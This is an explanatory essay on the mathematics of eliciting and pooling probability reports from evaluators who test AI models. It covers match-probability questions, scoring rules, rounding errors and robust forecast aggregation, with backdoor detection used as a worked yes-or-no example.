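By the same reasoning, the probability that both pass is (1 − p) × (c(1 − p) + 1)/(c + 1). Let s be the sum of the squared outcome probabilities, p² + (1 − p)². Adding the two cases gives

b = (cs + 1)/(c + 1) = s + (1 − s)/(c + 1).

Someone who knew the failure rate exactly would expect a match with probability s. The second term is the extra chance of a match that comes from not knowing the rate, and it shrinks as testing accumulates. Solving for c gives

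c = (1 − b)/(b − s).

For A, s is 0.68 and b is 0.7091, so c is 0.2909/0.0291, or 10. B also has an s of 0.68, but B's b of 0.6832 gives a total count of 100. C has an s of 0.9232 and a b of 0.9247, which gives 50. (With only four decimals, B's figure comes out at 99 and C's at 50.2.)

The published paper and the longer version by Frongillo and colleagues both print the formula for b with a minus sign before s. For A, that would make the match probability −0.65. Their formula for c is correct, so the theorem still holds.

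The developer can now pool all three reports. The records contain 2, 20 and 2 failures in total counts of 10, 100 and 50. After removing two of the three copies of the shared prior, she gets

(2 + 20 + 2 − 2)/(10 + 100 + 50 − 4) = 22/156, or 14.1%.

She would have reached the same figure from the test logs, which show 21 failures in 154 tests.

To reward honest answers, Frongillo and colleagues add a logarithmic score for the result of the first run to a Brier score for the match. The Brier score is 2bM − b², where b is the reported probability of a match and M is 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't. Each answer affects only its own score, so an evaluator maximizes the expected total by answering both questions truthfully. Any other pair of strictly proper scores would also work.

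The method also works when a run has more than two possible results. Suppose testers grade each run as a pass, a minor failure or a serious failure. An evaluator's record, including imaginary tests, contains 8, 8 and 4 of these. The evaluator reports probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a match probability of 39.05%. The three probabilities give an s of 0.36, and the formula then gives a total count of 20. Multiplying 20 by each probability gives back the original counts.

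### Rounding the answers

The formula divides by the difference between the match probability and s, which for B is only 0.0032. If everyone rounds to whole percentages, A's 71% still gives a reasonable total count of 9.7. B's 68% equals s, so the developer would have to divide by zero. C's 92% is below s and gives a total count of −25.

Anyone who predicts a 20% chance of failure and has a total count above 63 will round their match probability to 68%. More generally, a small error in b changes c by about (c + 1)²/(1 − s) times as much. For B, an error of 0.01 percentage points changes the total count by about 3, and an error of 0.1 points changes it by about 30.

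Rounding p also causes errors, because s depends on p. If B had run 97 tests instead of 98 and seen the same 19 failures, B's estimate would be 20/99, or 20.2%, and the match probability would be 68.08%. If B gave the match probability to full precision but rounded the estimate to 20%, the developer would infer a total count of 395 instead of 99.

The hardest case is common in safety testing, where most runs pass. After 100 tests without a failure, an evaluator gives the next run a 0.98% chance of failing, and b exceeds s by only 0.0002. If the evaluator rounds both answers to a tenth of a percentage point, the developer infers a total count of 24 instead of 102.

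People usually round far more coarsely than that. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found that 49% were multiples of ten percentage points and another 25% were other multiples of five. Rounding the forecasts further, into seven equal bins, made the average Brier score about 2% worse, though it made the best forecasters' scores 40% worse. Rounding this coarse would make the match question useless, even though it does little harm to most people's forecasts.

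Some evidence suggests that people take more care near the ends of the scale, where the match probabilities for safe models lie. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations in the Health and Retirement Study*, found that about half of survey respondents gave finer answers near 0 and 100 than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. But even the finer answers were still much coarser than hundredths of a percentage point.

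AI evaluators can easily write more digits, and there is some reason to let them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports experiments in which smaller response scales increased language models' error on Bayesian probability problems.

Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects to rounding to signal doubt, partly because the error carries into later calculations. In his example, rounding a risk of 12% to 10% puts an error of one sixth into every later calculation that uses it. The match formula magnifies such errors because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers and divides by the result.

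#### Asking a different question

The developer can reduce the problem by asking instead how likely the second run is to fail if the first one does. Call this probability q. Since q = (cp + 1)/(c + 1), the total count is

c = (1 − q)/(q − p).

The difference q − p is much larger than b − s. Rounded to whole percentages, A answers 27%, B 21% and C 6%, and the recovered total counts are about 10, 79 and 47. The evaluator with 100 clean tests answers 1% and 2%, which gives a recovered total count of 98.

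In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) describe a similar method for training machine-learning models. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and let it see the first answer while it predicts the second. If seeing the first answer changes the model's prediction, the model did not know the true distribution of answers, just as a student who gains from looking at a neighbor's paper did not already know the material. They measure this gap in the model's knowledge as p(q − p), which in the developer's case is the variance of an evaluator's belief about the failure rate.

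An even simpler fix is to ask each evaluator how many tests they ran and how many failed. The developer then calculates p and b herself, to as many digits as she likes, and pays the evaluator as if they had reported those figures. Each pair of counts gives a different pair of probabilities, so an evaluator whose beliefs fit the model still does best by telling the truth. Rounding is no longer a problem, but the reward for telling the truth is very small.

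### The cost of overstating the evidence

The Brier score penalizes an evaluator who misreports the match probability by the square of the error, on average. If the developer pays $1,000 per unit, B loses about one cent by claiming a total count of 50 instead of 100. A loses 67 cents by claiming 100 instead of 10, and can't lose more than 85 cents with any claimed count as long as A keeps reporting a 20% risk. The evaluator with 100 clean tests would lose about 0.004 cents by claiming unlimited evidence for the same estimate.

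Such claims can change a decision. Suppose C would like the model to meet the developer's 10% standard for release. C honestly reports a 4% risk but gives a match probability of 92.36% instead of 92.47%, which implies a total count of 200 instead of 50. The pooled estimate falls from 14.1% to

(2 + 20 + 8 − 2)/(10 + 100 + 200 − 4) = 28/306, or 9.2%,

and the developer releases the model. The lie costs C about an eighth of a cent on average.

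She could raise the stakes, but to make this lie cost even $100 she would have to pay about $79 million per unit. C's payment would then differ by about $146 million depending on whether the two runs matched. Asking for q instead doesn't help much. She can pay for that answer only when the first run fails, and under that rule C's exaggeration costs 0.8 cents.

The theorem is still correct because it assumes that evaluators care only about their expected payment, in which case even an eighth of a cent is enough to motivate an accurate answer. But an evaluator who has any other interest in the result, or who would rather not spend five minutes on the arithmetic, has little reason to answer accurately. The payment is better at avoiding penalties for honest evaluators than at deterring dishonest ones.

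### Scoring on a larger batch

The developer can strengthen the incentive by making more fresh runs and asking evaluators to predict how many will fail. If an evaluator's belief about the failure rate is a Beta distribution, their prediction for the number of failures in m runs is a beta-binomial distribution with mean mp and a spread that depends on the evaluator's total count.

To find the spread, count each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. One run has a variance of p(1 − p). Two runs are also correlated in the evaluator's mind, because a failure in one suggests a higher failure rate and so a failure in the other. Their covariance is the probability that both fail minus p², which is pq − p², or p(1 − p)/(c + 1). The variance of the total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

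m × p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) × p(1 − p)/(c + 1) = m × p(1 − p) × (c + m)/(c + 1).

For 100 fresh runs, this gives A a variance of 160 (a standard deviation of 12.6 failures) and B a variance of 31.7 (5.6 failures). Someone certain of the rate would have a variance of 16 (4.0 failures).

| Fresh runs | Standard deviation if certain of 20% | B's standard deviation | A's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
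| 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 41.7 | 121.2 |

The differences grow because random variation between runs adds to the variance in proportion to m, while uncertainty about the rate adds in proportion to m². With two runs, nearly all the variance comes from random variation. With 100 runs, uncertainty about the rate accounts for about 145 of A's variance of 160 and half of B's variance of 31.7.

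Rounding does less harm here too. If R is the evaluator's variance divided by m × p(1 − p), the total count is (m − R)/(R − 1). If A, B and C round their standard deviations for 100 runs to 13, 6 and 3 failures, the developer recovers total counts of about 9, 78 and 73. The counts for B and C are well off the true 100 and 50, but still usable.

The developer can pay for these predictions by asking each evaluator for an estimate and a total count, calculating the probability that the two imply for every number of failures from 0 to 100, and applying the logarithmic score to the number that occurs. At $1,000 per unit, claiming a total count of 200 now costs C about $130 on average, compared with 9 cents under the same score with two runs.

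#### What the extra runs cost

After 100 fresh runs, the developer has a good deal of evidence of her own. Suppose 14 of them fail. With a uniform prior and no data from the evaluators, she would estimate a risk of 15/102, or 14.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. Adding the 154 tests of A, B and C would change the estimate to 36/256, or 14.1%, and reduce the standard deviation to 2.2 points. Most of that improvement comes from B and C. If she had hired only A, the standard deviation would have fallen from 3.5 points to 3.3, and she would have done better to make eight more runs herself.

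A large batch therefore makes sense only if the evaluators together know much more than she would learn from the batch, or if she doesn't have to make it every time. She could announce that after the reports are in, she will draw lots to decide whether to make 100 fresh runs, with a probability of one in fifty, or pay a flat fee. This averages two runs per round, the same as the match question. C's exaggeration would cost $2.60 on average, about thirty times as much as under the logarithmic score with two runs every time. She could also raise the stakes for the rounds in which she makes the batch. But evaluators have to trust the lottery, and an evaluator who dislikes gambling may not treat a one-in-fifty chance of losing $130 as equivalent to losing $2.60.

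### Why some questions need more than one observation

The match question is one case of a more general result. In *Multi-Observation Elicitation*, Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues (2017) studied which features of a probability distribution people can be paid to reveal when the payment depends on several independent observations. They credit earlier work with the idea of flipping a coin twice to learn how confident someone is about it.

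Their main example is the variance, which no payment can directly elicit by scoring a single number on a single observation. Suppose one forecaster is certain that an hour of testing will produce no failures, another is certain that it will produce ten, and a third thinks the two cases equally likely. The first two should report a variance of zero, and the third should report 25. But the third forecaster's expected payment for any report is the average of what the other two expect for that report. Since zero is the best report for both of them, it is also the best for the third.

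A second observation removes the obstacle. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, half the squared difference between them, ½(y₁ − y₂)², equals the variance on average. The developer can therefore ask for the variance and pay according to how close the answer is to this number. In the example, the two draws differ by ten half the time and are equal otherwise, so the squared difference averages 50, and half of that is 25.

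*Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015) also describes the alternative of scoring the expected value and the expected square on one observation, as the developer did when she counted failures. This doesn't work with pass/fail results, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so the expected square always equals the expected value.

The two fresh runs are independent once the failure rate is fixed, but they are correlated for an evaluator who doesn't know the rate. For pass/fail results, half the squared difference is ½ when the runs disagree and zero when they match, so its expected value is (1 − b)/2. For A this is 0.1455, which is the random variation A expects would remain even if A knew the rate. A's total variance for one run is p(1 − p), or 0.16. The remaining 0.0145 is the variance of A's belief about the rate, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 12 percentage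 points. So the developer can use the answer to the first question to calculate the total variance, use the answer to the match question to calculate the part that more testing couldn't remove, and subtract to find how uncertain A is about the rate.

#### Trading reports for observations

Casalaina-Martin and colleagues call the possible combinations of reports and observations the elicitation frontier. For the variance, the frontier includes two reports with one observation and one report with two observations. For other quantities, a second observation can replace many more reports. Suppose a run can end in any of 50 ways and the developer wants only s, the chance that two runs match when the probabilities of all 50 results are known. She would need 49 reports, enough to specify the whole distribution, if each payment used one observation, but only one report if each payment used two. Ecologists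 use a closely related number to measure the diversity of species in a region, where there may be thousands of possible results.

More complicated features can need more observations. Eliciting the probability that k runs all give the same result takes k observations if the evaluator reports only one number and there are at least three possible results. Han, Wang and Wu (2025) apply the same idea to economic inequality in *Higher-order Gini indices*. They measure inequality by the expected gap between the richest and poorest of n randomly chosen people, and show that n observations are enough to elicit it. Some features cannot be elicited with a single smooth report, however many observations are used to score it.

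Restrictions on the payments can also increase the number of observations needed. One observation is normally enough to elicit the average of a bounded quantity. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) finds that two are necessary under several added requirements, including that payments are never negative and stay within an expected budget.

Two fresh runs are enough for A, B and C because a Beta distribution is fully determined by its mean and variance. Other beliefs can depend on more than these two numbers. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) show in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* that k independent observations per case give good estimates of the first k moments of such a belief (its mean, its variance and further measures of its shape). As k grows, the error in the estimate of the whole distribution shrinks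 in proportion to 1/√k.

Their example is a computer program that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a fracture that needs a cast. The scans given this score may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, but the program can't distinguish them. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the opinions split evenly in both cases. With two independent opinions per scan, the doctors disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear.

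An evaluator could hold the second kind of belief about an AI model. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the developer forgot to install a safety filter, in which case every run will fail, and that otherwise no run will. Their match probability is 100%, and the formula gives a total count of zero. After subtracting the prior's two imaginary tests, the developer would conclude that the evaluator had run minus two tests. The evaluator's answers are honest, but their belief isn't a Beta distribution, so it doesn't correspond to any number of tests.

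#### Making the second run independent

Training data for machine learning usually contains only one observed answer per case. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) offers algorithms for such data sets, and Casalaina-Martin and colleagues grouped neighboring cases as if they were repeated observations of one case. Nobody can collect a second observation of a patient's recovery or next year's election, but a developer testing an AI model can get one by running the model again.

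She has to draw the second run afresh, including the prompt. If she uses the same prompt twice, the results may match because the model tends to respond to it the same way. Evaluators who know this will report higher match probabilities, and the formula will make them all look as if they had hardly tested. In the extreme case, she counts one result twice. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) considers this case for models trained to predict pairs. Because the two results are perfectly correlated, the predicting model can learn only its total uncertainty and can't separate the part due to missing knowledge from the part due to random variation.

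## Yes-or-no questions, where the amount of testing need not be recovered

A model either contains a backdoor (a secret trigger that sets off harmful behavior) or it doesn't. Each test gives imperfect evidence about that fixed fact, and there is no long-run rate to estimate. For questions like this, the developer can pool the reports correctly after a single fresh run, without learning how many tests anyone ran.

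Suppose each test either flags the model or clears it, and is right 80% of the time whether or not there is a backdoor. A flag is then four times as likely from a model with a backdoor as from one without. By Bayes' rule, each flag multiplies the odds of a backdoor by four, and each clear result divides them by four. An evaluator who starts from even odds and sees f flags and g clear results ends up with odds of

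4^(f − g) to 1.

One flag gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A record of 51 flags and 50 clear results gives the same odds, because 50 of the flags cancel the clear results. New evidence also affects both evaluators equally, since one more flag would take either of them to 16 to 1. The two records are therefore interchangeable, unlike A's and B's, and this is the condition Frongillo and colleagues set for pooling after one fresh run.

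Ho and colleagues prove this for questions with any number of possible answers. In their model, each signal shows the truth with a known probability and otherwise shows an answer picked at random from all the possible ones. (A yes-or-no test that is right 80% of the time shows the truth 60% of the time and gives a random answer the other 40%.) A set of one signal for each answer cancels out, so with three possible answers, counts of 5, 3 and 1 lead to the same belief as 4, 2 and 0. Each report corresponds to exactly one set of differences between the counts. The developer adds up the differences and converts the total back into a probability.

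Ho and colleagues present this as settling a case described as impossible in the 2015 paper. One of their referees objected to that description and called the theorem very simple. The earlier impossibility result still holds, because it concerns a coin of unknown bias, and the later paper is about a different question.

The developer can pay for honest reports without finding out whether the backdoor exists. She runs one more test herself and scores each evaluator's prediction of its result. An evaluator who believes with probability p that the backdoor exists expects a flag with probability 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. A belief of 80% therefore becomes a prediction of 68%, which she can convert back to 80%. The test's noise weakens the incentive to be honest. With the Brier score at $1,000 per unit, an evaluator who believes 80% but answers as if they believed 60% loses $14.40 on average,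 compared with $40 if she could score them on whether the backdoor exists.

### Multiplying odds and counting the prior once

If two evaluators tested separately and both report 80%, their records together contain two more flags than clear results. The pooled odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%.

Plain multiplication works here only because the prior odds are even. Suppose instead that everyone starts from a 10% chance of a backdoor, or odds of 1 to 9. One flag raises the odds to 4 to 9, so an evaluator who has seen one reports 30.8%. Two such evaluators have two flags between them, which makes the correct odds 16 to 9, or 64%. Multiplying their reports gives 16 to 81, or 16.5%, and two warnings would have made the developer less worried than one. The product contains the prior twice, so she has to divide one copy out. For m evaluators with odds o₁ to oₘ and prior odds o₀,

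pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ / o₀^(m − 1).

With a high prior, the mistake goes the other way. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which the prior is 80% and two experts each report odds of 8 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, but the evidence supports only 16 to 1.

The evaluators can use different tests. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) points out that an ideal pooler needs only the prior and the individual reports, provided the evaluators' evidence is independent given the true answer. One evaluator could run a test that is right 60% of the time while another reads the training logs.

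In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulated two models with independent evidence to measure the loss from using the wrong formula. With even prior odds, averaging the reports lost 21% of the gain in logarithmic score that correct pooling achieved over always answering 50%. With a 30% prior, multiplying the odds without removing the extra copy of the prior lost about 16% of the gain over always answering 30%.

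The developer also has to know which prior the evaluators used, and the error from getting it wrong grows with the number of reports. If ten evaluators started from 10% and she assumes they started from 5%, her pooled odds will be about 830 times too high. She can avoid this by asking each evaluator for their prior, as long as they took it into account. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) adapts the formula to experts who give the prior too little weight. If two evaluators ignored the 10% prior, each would report 80% after one flag. The developer should then multiply the prior in once, which gives 64% again. If she divided it out as usual, she would get odds of 144 to 1, or 99.3%.

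### A hidden flaw or a failure rate?

Multiplying odds works for the backdoor because each report gives the evaluator's whole belief about it. A reported failure rate is only the average of the evaluator's distribution over possible rates. The developer could multiply those distributions, but multiplying their averages makes no sense.

Tammet and colleagues give an example in which a model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one evaluation and 18 of 20 in another. If the tasks are all different, the combined record is 30 failures in 40. Under the uniform prior, the two evaluators would report 59.1% and 86.4%, and the correct pooled estimate is 31/42, or 73.8%. Multiplying the two evaluators' odds instead gives 90.1%.

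The gap widens as more evaluators agree. Here is what the developer should conclude if every evaluator reports 20%, with even prior odds for the flaw and a uniform prior for the rate:

| Evaluators reporting 20% | Hidden flaw | Failure rate, 8 tests each | Failure rate, 98 tests each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 14.3% | 19.5% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 13.4% | 19.5% |

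A developer who multiplied odds when the question was about a rate would estimate the risk at one in a million for a model that fails in about one in five runs.

The opposite mistake, treating a yes-or-no question as a failure rate, can be just as dangerous. Suppose the prior probability of a backdoor is 1%, and three evaluators each run one test, see a flag and report 3.9%. If the person pooling the reports averages them, she gets 3.9% and releases the model because that is below her 10% limit. The correct pooled estimate is 39%.

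Questions about how a model came to be are usually about fixed facts, such as whether its training data included the answers to a benchmark, while questions about how often it will do something, such as give in to a jailbreak, are about rates. "Does the model fail more than 1% of the time?" is about a rate even though the answer is yes or no. A single test has no fixed accuracy for this question, because a model that fails 30% of the time is obvious within a few runs, but one that fails 1.1% of the time looks almost the same as one that fails 0.9% of the time. The amount of testing therefore matters as much as it did for A and B.

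Some questions fall in between because a hidden fact sets the rate. Chen and colleagues study this case, with an example of a patient who belongs to either a low-risk or a high-risk group. Suppose a model fails on 2% of runs if its safety filter is on and 50% if somebody forgot to install it, and the prior chance that it is missing is one in four. The prior estimate of the risk is then 14%. An evaluator who comes to think the filter is equally likely to be on or missing reports 26%. To pool such reports, the developer first converts each one into odds that the filter is missing, using

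(report − 2%) / (50% − report),

and then multiplies those odds and divides out the extra copies of the prior. Five independent reports of 26% give odds of 81 to 1 that the filter is missing, and so a risk of 49.4%. If she had multiplied the ordinary odds of failure instead, she would have got 88%, although the risk can't be above 50% whatever the truth about the filter.

### When the tests are less accurate than everyone thinks

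The evaluator with 51 flags and 50 clear results should doubt the assumptions behind the estimate. If the tests are right 80% of the time, a model with a backdoor would produce that split about once in 39 billion batches of 101 tests, and a clean model would produce it even less often. More likely, the tests are much less accurate than 80%, or the question is really about a rate. But the developer sees only a reported 80% probability of a backdoor, the same as from someone who ran one test and got a flag. She doesn't need the test counts if the assumptions are right, but with the counts she could have seen that they were wrong.

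Suppose the tests are right only 60% of the time. A flag should then multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4. If two evaluators each have three more flags than clear results, they each report 64 to 1, and the developer multiplies these to get 4,096 to 1. The correct odds are about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%.

With even prior odds, an error like this multiplies the logarithm of everyone's odds by the same factor. Tammet and colleagues show how to undo this. If all the evaluators report 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1, the developer should take the square root of each report's odds before multiplying them. When Tammet and colleagues simulated reports exaggerated in this way, multiplying the odds without this correction produced about eight times the loss of a plain average. So if the developer suspects overconfidence but can't measure it, averaging may be safer even for a yes-or-no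 question.

Chen and colleagues offer a compromise for a developer who has two reports and knows neither the prior nor the two possible failure rates. The developer raises each report's odds to the power 0.585 before multiplying them, so two reports of 80% pool to 83.5%. In the worst case they found with independent evidence, the average squared gap between this estimate and the ideal one was 0.0255, compared with 0.0625 for a plain average. They proved that no formula can guarantee an average squared gap below 0.0234.

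Pooled results from tests for dangerous abilities are especially sensitive to errors in the assumed accuracy of the test. If a capable model would succeed at a task on one attempt in five, each failed attempt multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 0.8. Starting from even odds, pooling the estimates of two evaluators who each saw ten failures gives a 1.1% chance that the model is capable. If a capable model would succeed only one time in fifty, the same twenty failures leave a 40% chance.

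The developer also uses the test's accuracy to convert predictions of her fresh test into beliefs. If the test is right 80% of the time, a prediction of 68% means a belief of 80%, but she would read it as 95% if she thought the accuracy was 70%. Two such reports would then pool to odds of 361 to 1 instead of 16 to 1. Rounding can also cause errors. An evaluator with four more flags than clear results should predict a flag with probability 79.8%, but if that is rounded to 80%, the developer would infer that the evaluator is certain.

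### Paying for multiple-choice answers

Ho and colleagues doubt that people can reliably tell a belief of 92% from one of 93%, so they also consider giving evaluators a few options instead. The developer then has to find payments that make each evaluator pick the option containing their belief.

Payments can't make people choose honestly from every set of options. If an option pays u when there is a flaw and v when there isn't, someone who thinks a flaw has probability p expects pu + (1 − p)v, which is a straight line in p. An option with a higher expected payment than another at both 10% and 90% therefore also has a higher one at 50%, so no payment can make people choose honestly between "I'm fairly sure, one way or the other" and "I'm unsure". Each option has to cover a single unbroken range of beliefs.

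When there are more than two possible results, the divisions that work are called power diagrams. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, describe these by giving each option a point and a weight. A belief belongs to the option with the smallest squared distance to its point, after subtracting the square of the weight. Asking whether sun, rain or snow is most likely tomorrow gives a division of this kind, and a fixed prize for a correct answer rewards honesty. They also draw a division of the same three forecasts that has straight borders but isn't a power diagram, because no single set of payments can produce all of its borders at once. Their paper supplies a linear program (a standard type of optimization problem) that checks any proposed division.

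#### Where to put a single cut-off

If the developer can offer only two options, 50% seems the natural place to divide them. Ho and colleagues prove that it is the best cut-off for one respondent when the aim is to guess the right answer as often as possible. (A developer with a 10% standard for release has a different aim, and would rather know which side of 10% her only evaluator is on.)

With many respondents, the best cut-off is at the prior, which amounts to asking whether each evaluator saw more evidence for the flaw than against it. Suppose ten evaluators start from a 10% chance of a backdoor and run one test each. Even those who see a flag reach only 30.8%, so if the question is whether a backdoor is more likely than not, all ten answer no. If the question is whether the chance is above or below 10%, each answer reveals the test result. Eight flags and two clear results would then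 give odds of 4^6 to 9, or about 455 to 1, in favor of a backdoor.

Ho and colleagues found this result by numerical calculation, assuming that everyone has seen the same number of signals. That assumption matters because the amount of testing becomes relevant again when answers have only two options. An answer of "above 10%" should multiply the odds by 4 if the evaluator ran one test, but by about 50 if they ran nine, because a majority of nine tests is right 98% of the time. Unlike a full probability, the answer "above 10%" doesn't convey this difference.

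Their practical method for pooling such answers sets this problem aside by assuming the same number of signals for everyone. For each option, it averages the records that would lead someone to choose that option. It then adds these averages across respondents and picks the most likely answer. They tested it on existing data sets in which workers had chosen an answer and one of two confidence levels, and it made fewer errors than majority voting on all of them. The improvement was small, at least on the task they plot, identifying national flags. A referee objected that majority voting was too weak a comparison because it ignores the prior.

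### Carpet or granite

Ho and colleagues then tested the cut-off on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 200 workers to label 20 blurred images of textures and told them that 80% showed carpet and 20% granite. In the baseline group, 105 workers chose between "carpet" and "granite". The other 95 said whether the probability of carpet was more than 80%. Everyone received 10 cents plus a bonus that depended on five randomly chosen images. The baseline group earned 4 cents for each correct answer. The other group earned 2 cents for correctly identifying carpet and 8 cents for granite, so a worker who thought the probability of carpet was 80% would expect to earn the same from either answer (0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8).

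The workers with the 80% cut-off chose the granite option more often on every image. Ho and colleagues pooled these workers' answers with the new method and the baseline answers by majority vote. The new question and method together gave considerably smaller errors across different numbers of randomly selected workers. Using either pooling method on the other group's answers made the errors larger. One referee read the results more modestly, as showing that the new design needs fewer workers to reach a given accuracy but does not make the final accuracy much higher.

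A referee also worried that the two groups' bonuses were unequal. A perfect worker could expect 20 cents in the baseline group and only 16 in the second group, so higher pay can't explain the second group's better results. But a baseline worker who always answered "carpet" could expect 16 cents, so looking carefully added at most 4. In the second group, a worker who always gave the same answer could expect only 8 cents, so looking carefully added up to 8. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from extra effort.

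The workers also knew the true proportion of carpet, but nobody can tell an evaluator what proportion of AI models have backdoors. The same referee asked what would happen if the assumed proportions were wrong. If evaluators actually start from an estimate of 1% and the developer puts the cut-off at 10%, one flag raises their estimate only to 3.9%, and they all answer "below" whatever they saw.

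## Language-model forecasters pooled without knowing what each one knows

Language models that forecast elections or share prices usually return one probability per question. Nobody can see how much evidence the model used, what prior it started from, or whether two models relied on the same news. A developer who gets only one probability from each evaluator lacks the same kinds of information.

The correct pooled estimate from reports of 20% and 4% is 5.2% if they came from A and C, but 14.2% if they came from B and C. A formula that uses only the reports gives the same answer in both cases, so it can't be right in both. The answer that minimizes the largest possible error is the midpoint, about 9.7%, which is off by 4.5 percentage points in either case. That is just below the developer's 10% standard, so she would release the model even when the correct estimate is 14.2%.

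If she has no idea how many tests either evaluator ran, the correct estimate could be anywhere from 3.6% to almost 20%. The midpoint, 11.8%, is close to the plain average of 12%, so averaging is a decent choice if she mainly wants to limit her largest possible error. It is a worse choice if she cares more about likely errors, because a 20% report that disagrees with C's probably comes from a small number of tests.

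### Two kinds of average

The linear average multiplies each report by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to one. Tammet and colleagues show that it is exactly right when the reports describe different situations, only one of which will apply. In their example, a claim about Cambridge has a 30% chance of being true if "Cambridge" refers to the English city and 80% if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both meanings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. Similarly, if A had tested only coding tasks and C only medical questions, and the next run were equally likely to be either, 12% would be correct however many tests each had run.

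The other common choice is to average log-odds, the logarithms of p/(1 − p). For two reports, this means multiplying the odds and taking the square root. Odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 24 give √(1/96), or about 0.102, which is a probability of 9.3%. Igor Douven's *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that some researchers recommend this average for calibrated forecasters with independent evidence, but it gives the wrong answer for a yes-or-no question with even prior odds. Two such forecasters who both report 80% should pool to 94%, but averaging their log-odds leaves them at 80%. According to Tammet and colleagues, the method is exact if both forecasters repeat the same evidence, or if both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies.

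Tammet and colleagues also prove that the linear average, the log-odds average and the plain product of the odds always fall on the same side of 50%. A comparison that only counts correct yes-or-no calls therefore can't show which is best. The methods lead to different decisions at the developer's 10% standard, since she would hold the model back at 12% and release it at 9.3%.

### Moving the average away from the prior

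A developer who knows the prior can take the plain average and push it further from the prior:

pooled estimate = prior + d × (average − prior).

If m evaluators all have total count n, and the shared prior is worth n₀ tests, the rule for pooling with known counts gives

d = mn / [mn − (m − 1)n₀].

Under the uniform prior, d for two evaluators is 1.5 if each ran one test, 1.11 if each ran 8 and 1.01 if each ran 98, so the adjustment shrinks as the evaluators run more tests. When the counts are unequal, the correct d is 1.18 for A and C and 0.94 for B and C. The developer can't tell from the reports which value to use.

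In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden study experts whose evidence partly substitutes for one another's. They show that pushing the pooled estimate away from a known prior by a suitable amount gives a better worst-case guarantee than any method that ignores the prior. But the right amount depends on how much evidence the experts share, from no push if they share all of it to a large push if they share none.

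The pooled estimate depends on the prior even when the forecasters agree. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, give an example in which the prior chance of rain is 30% and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 50%. Each forecaster's evidence raised the estimate above the prior, so combining the evidence should raise it further, to 70%. If the prior were 70%, the same two reports would pool to 30%.

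### Guarding against the worst case

A developer who knows neither the prior nor the quality of the evidence can look for a formula that does tolerably well in the worst case. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky began this work in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, mostly for two experts and a yes-or-no fact. They measure a formula by the average squared difference between its estimate and that of someone who knows everything about the experts' evidence.

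One of their formulas uses the average of the two reports in place of the prior. The developer multiplies the reported odds and divides by the odds of the average, which gives 7.1% for reports of 20% and 4%. A tuned version replaces the average with 0.49 times the sum of the reports, plus 0.02 if that sum is above one.

Another formula takes a weighted average in which each report p gets the weight 1/[p(1 − p)], so reports near 0 or 1 count for more. (If the reports are more than 40 percentage points apart, it uses the square roots of these weights.) The 4% report gets 81% of the weight, and the result is again 7.1%. This is no coincidence. For reports within 40 points of each other, both formulas simplify to

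p₁p₂(2 − p₁ − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)].

Chen and colleagues note that these precision weights give the best possible guarantee when one expert knows everything the other knows and more, and the developer can't tell which expert knows more. But the weights depend only on the report, so a report of 20% gets the same weight whether it comes from A or B.

For two unknown failure rates, Chen and colleagues raise the odds to the power 0.585, a compromise between the log-odds average (a power of ½) and the plain product (a power of 1). For a fixed yes-or-no fact, they recommend 0.517. With independent evidence, the worst average squared gap is then 0.0226, which is like being off by 15 percentage points, and no formula can get it below 0.0225. Guo and colleagues had already reached 0.0226 by having a computer search for the best formula, but the result was a numerical table rather than a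 formula a developer could write in one line.

| Rule applied to reports of 20% and 4% | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Linear average | 12.0% |
| Log-odds average | 9.3% |
| Product of odds to the power 0.517 | 8.6% |
| Tuned estimate of the prior | 7.2% |
| Average of the reports as the prior | 7.1% |
| Precision weights | 7.1% |
| Product of odds to the power 0.585 | 6.5% |
| Plain product of odds | 1.0% |

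Most of these rules improve on the linear average when pooling A and C, but all of them do worse than it when pooling B and C. The correct estimate for B and C is 14.2%, which is above the average, and the rules all give estimates below it.

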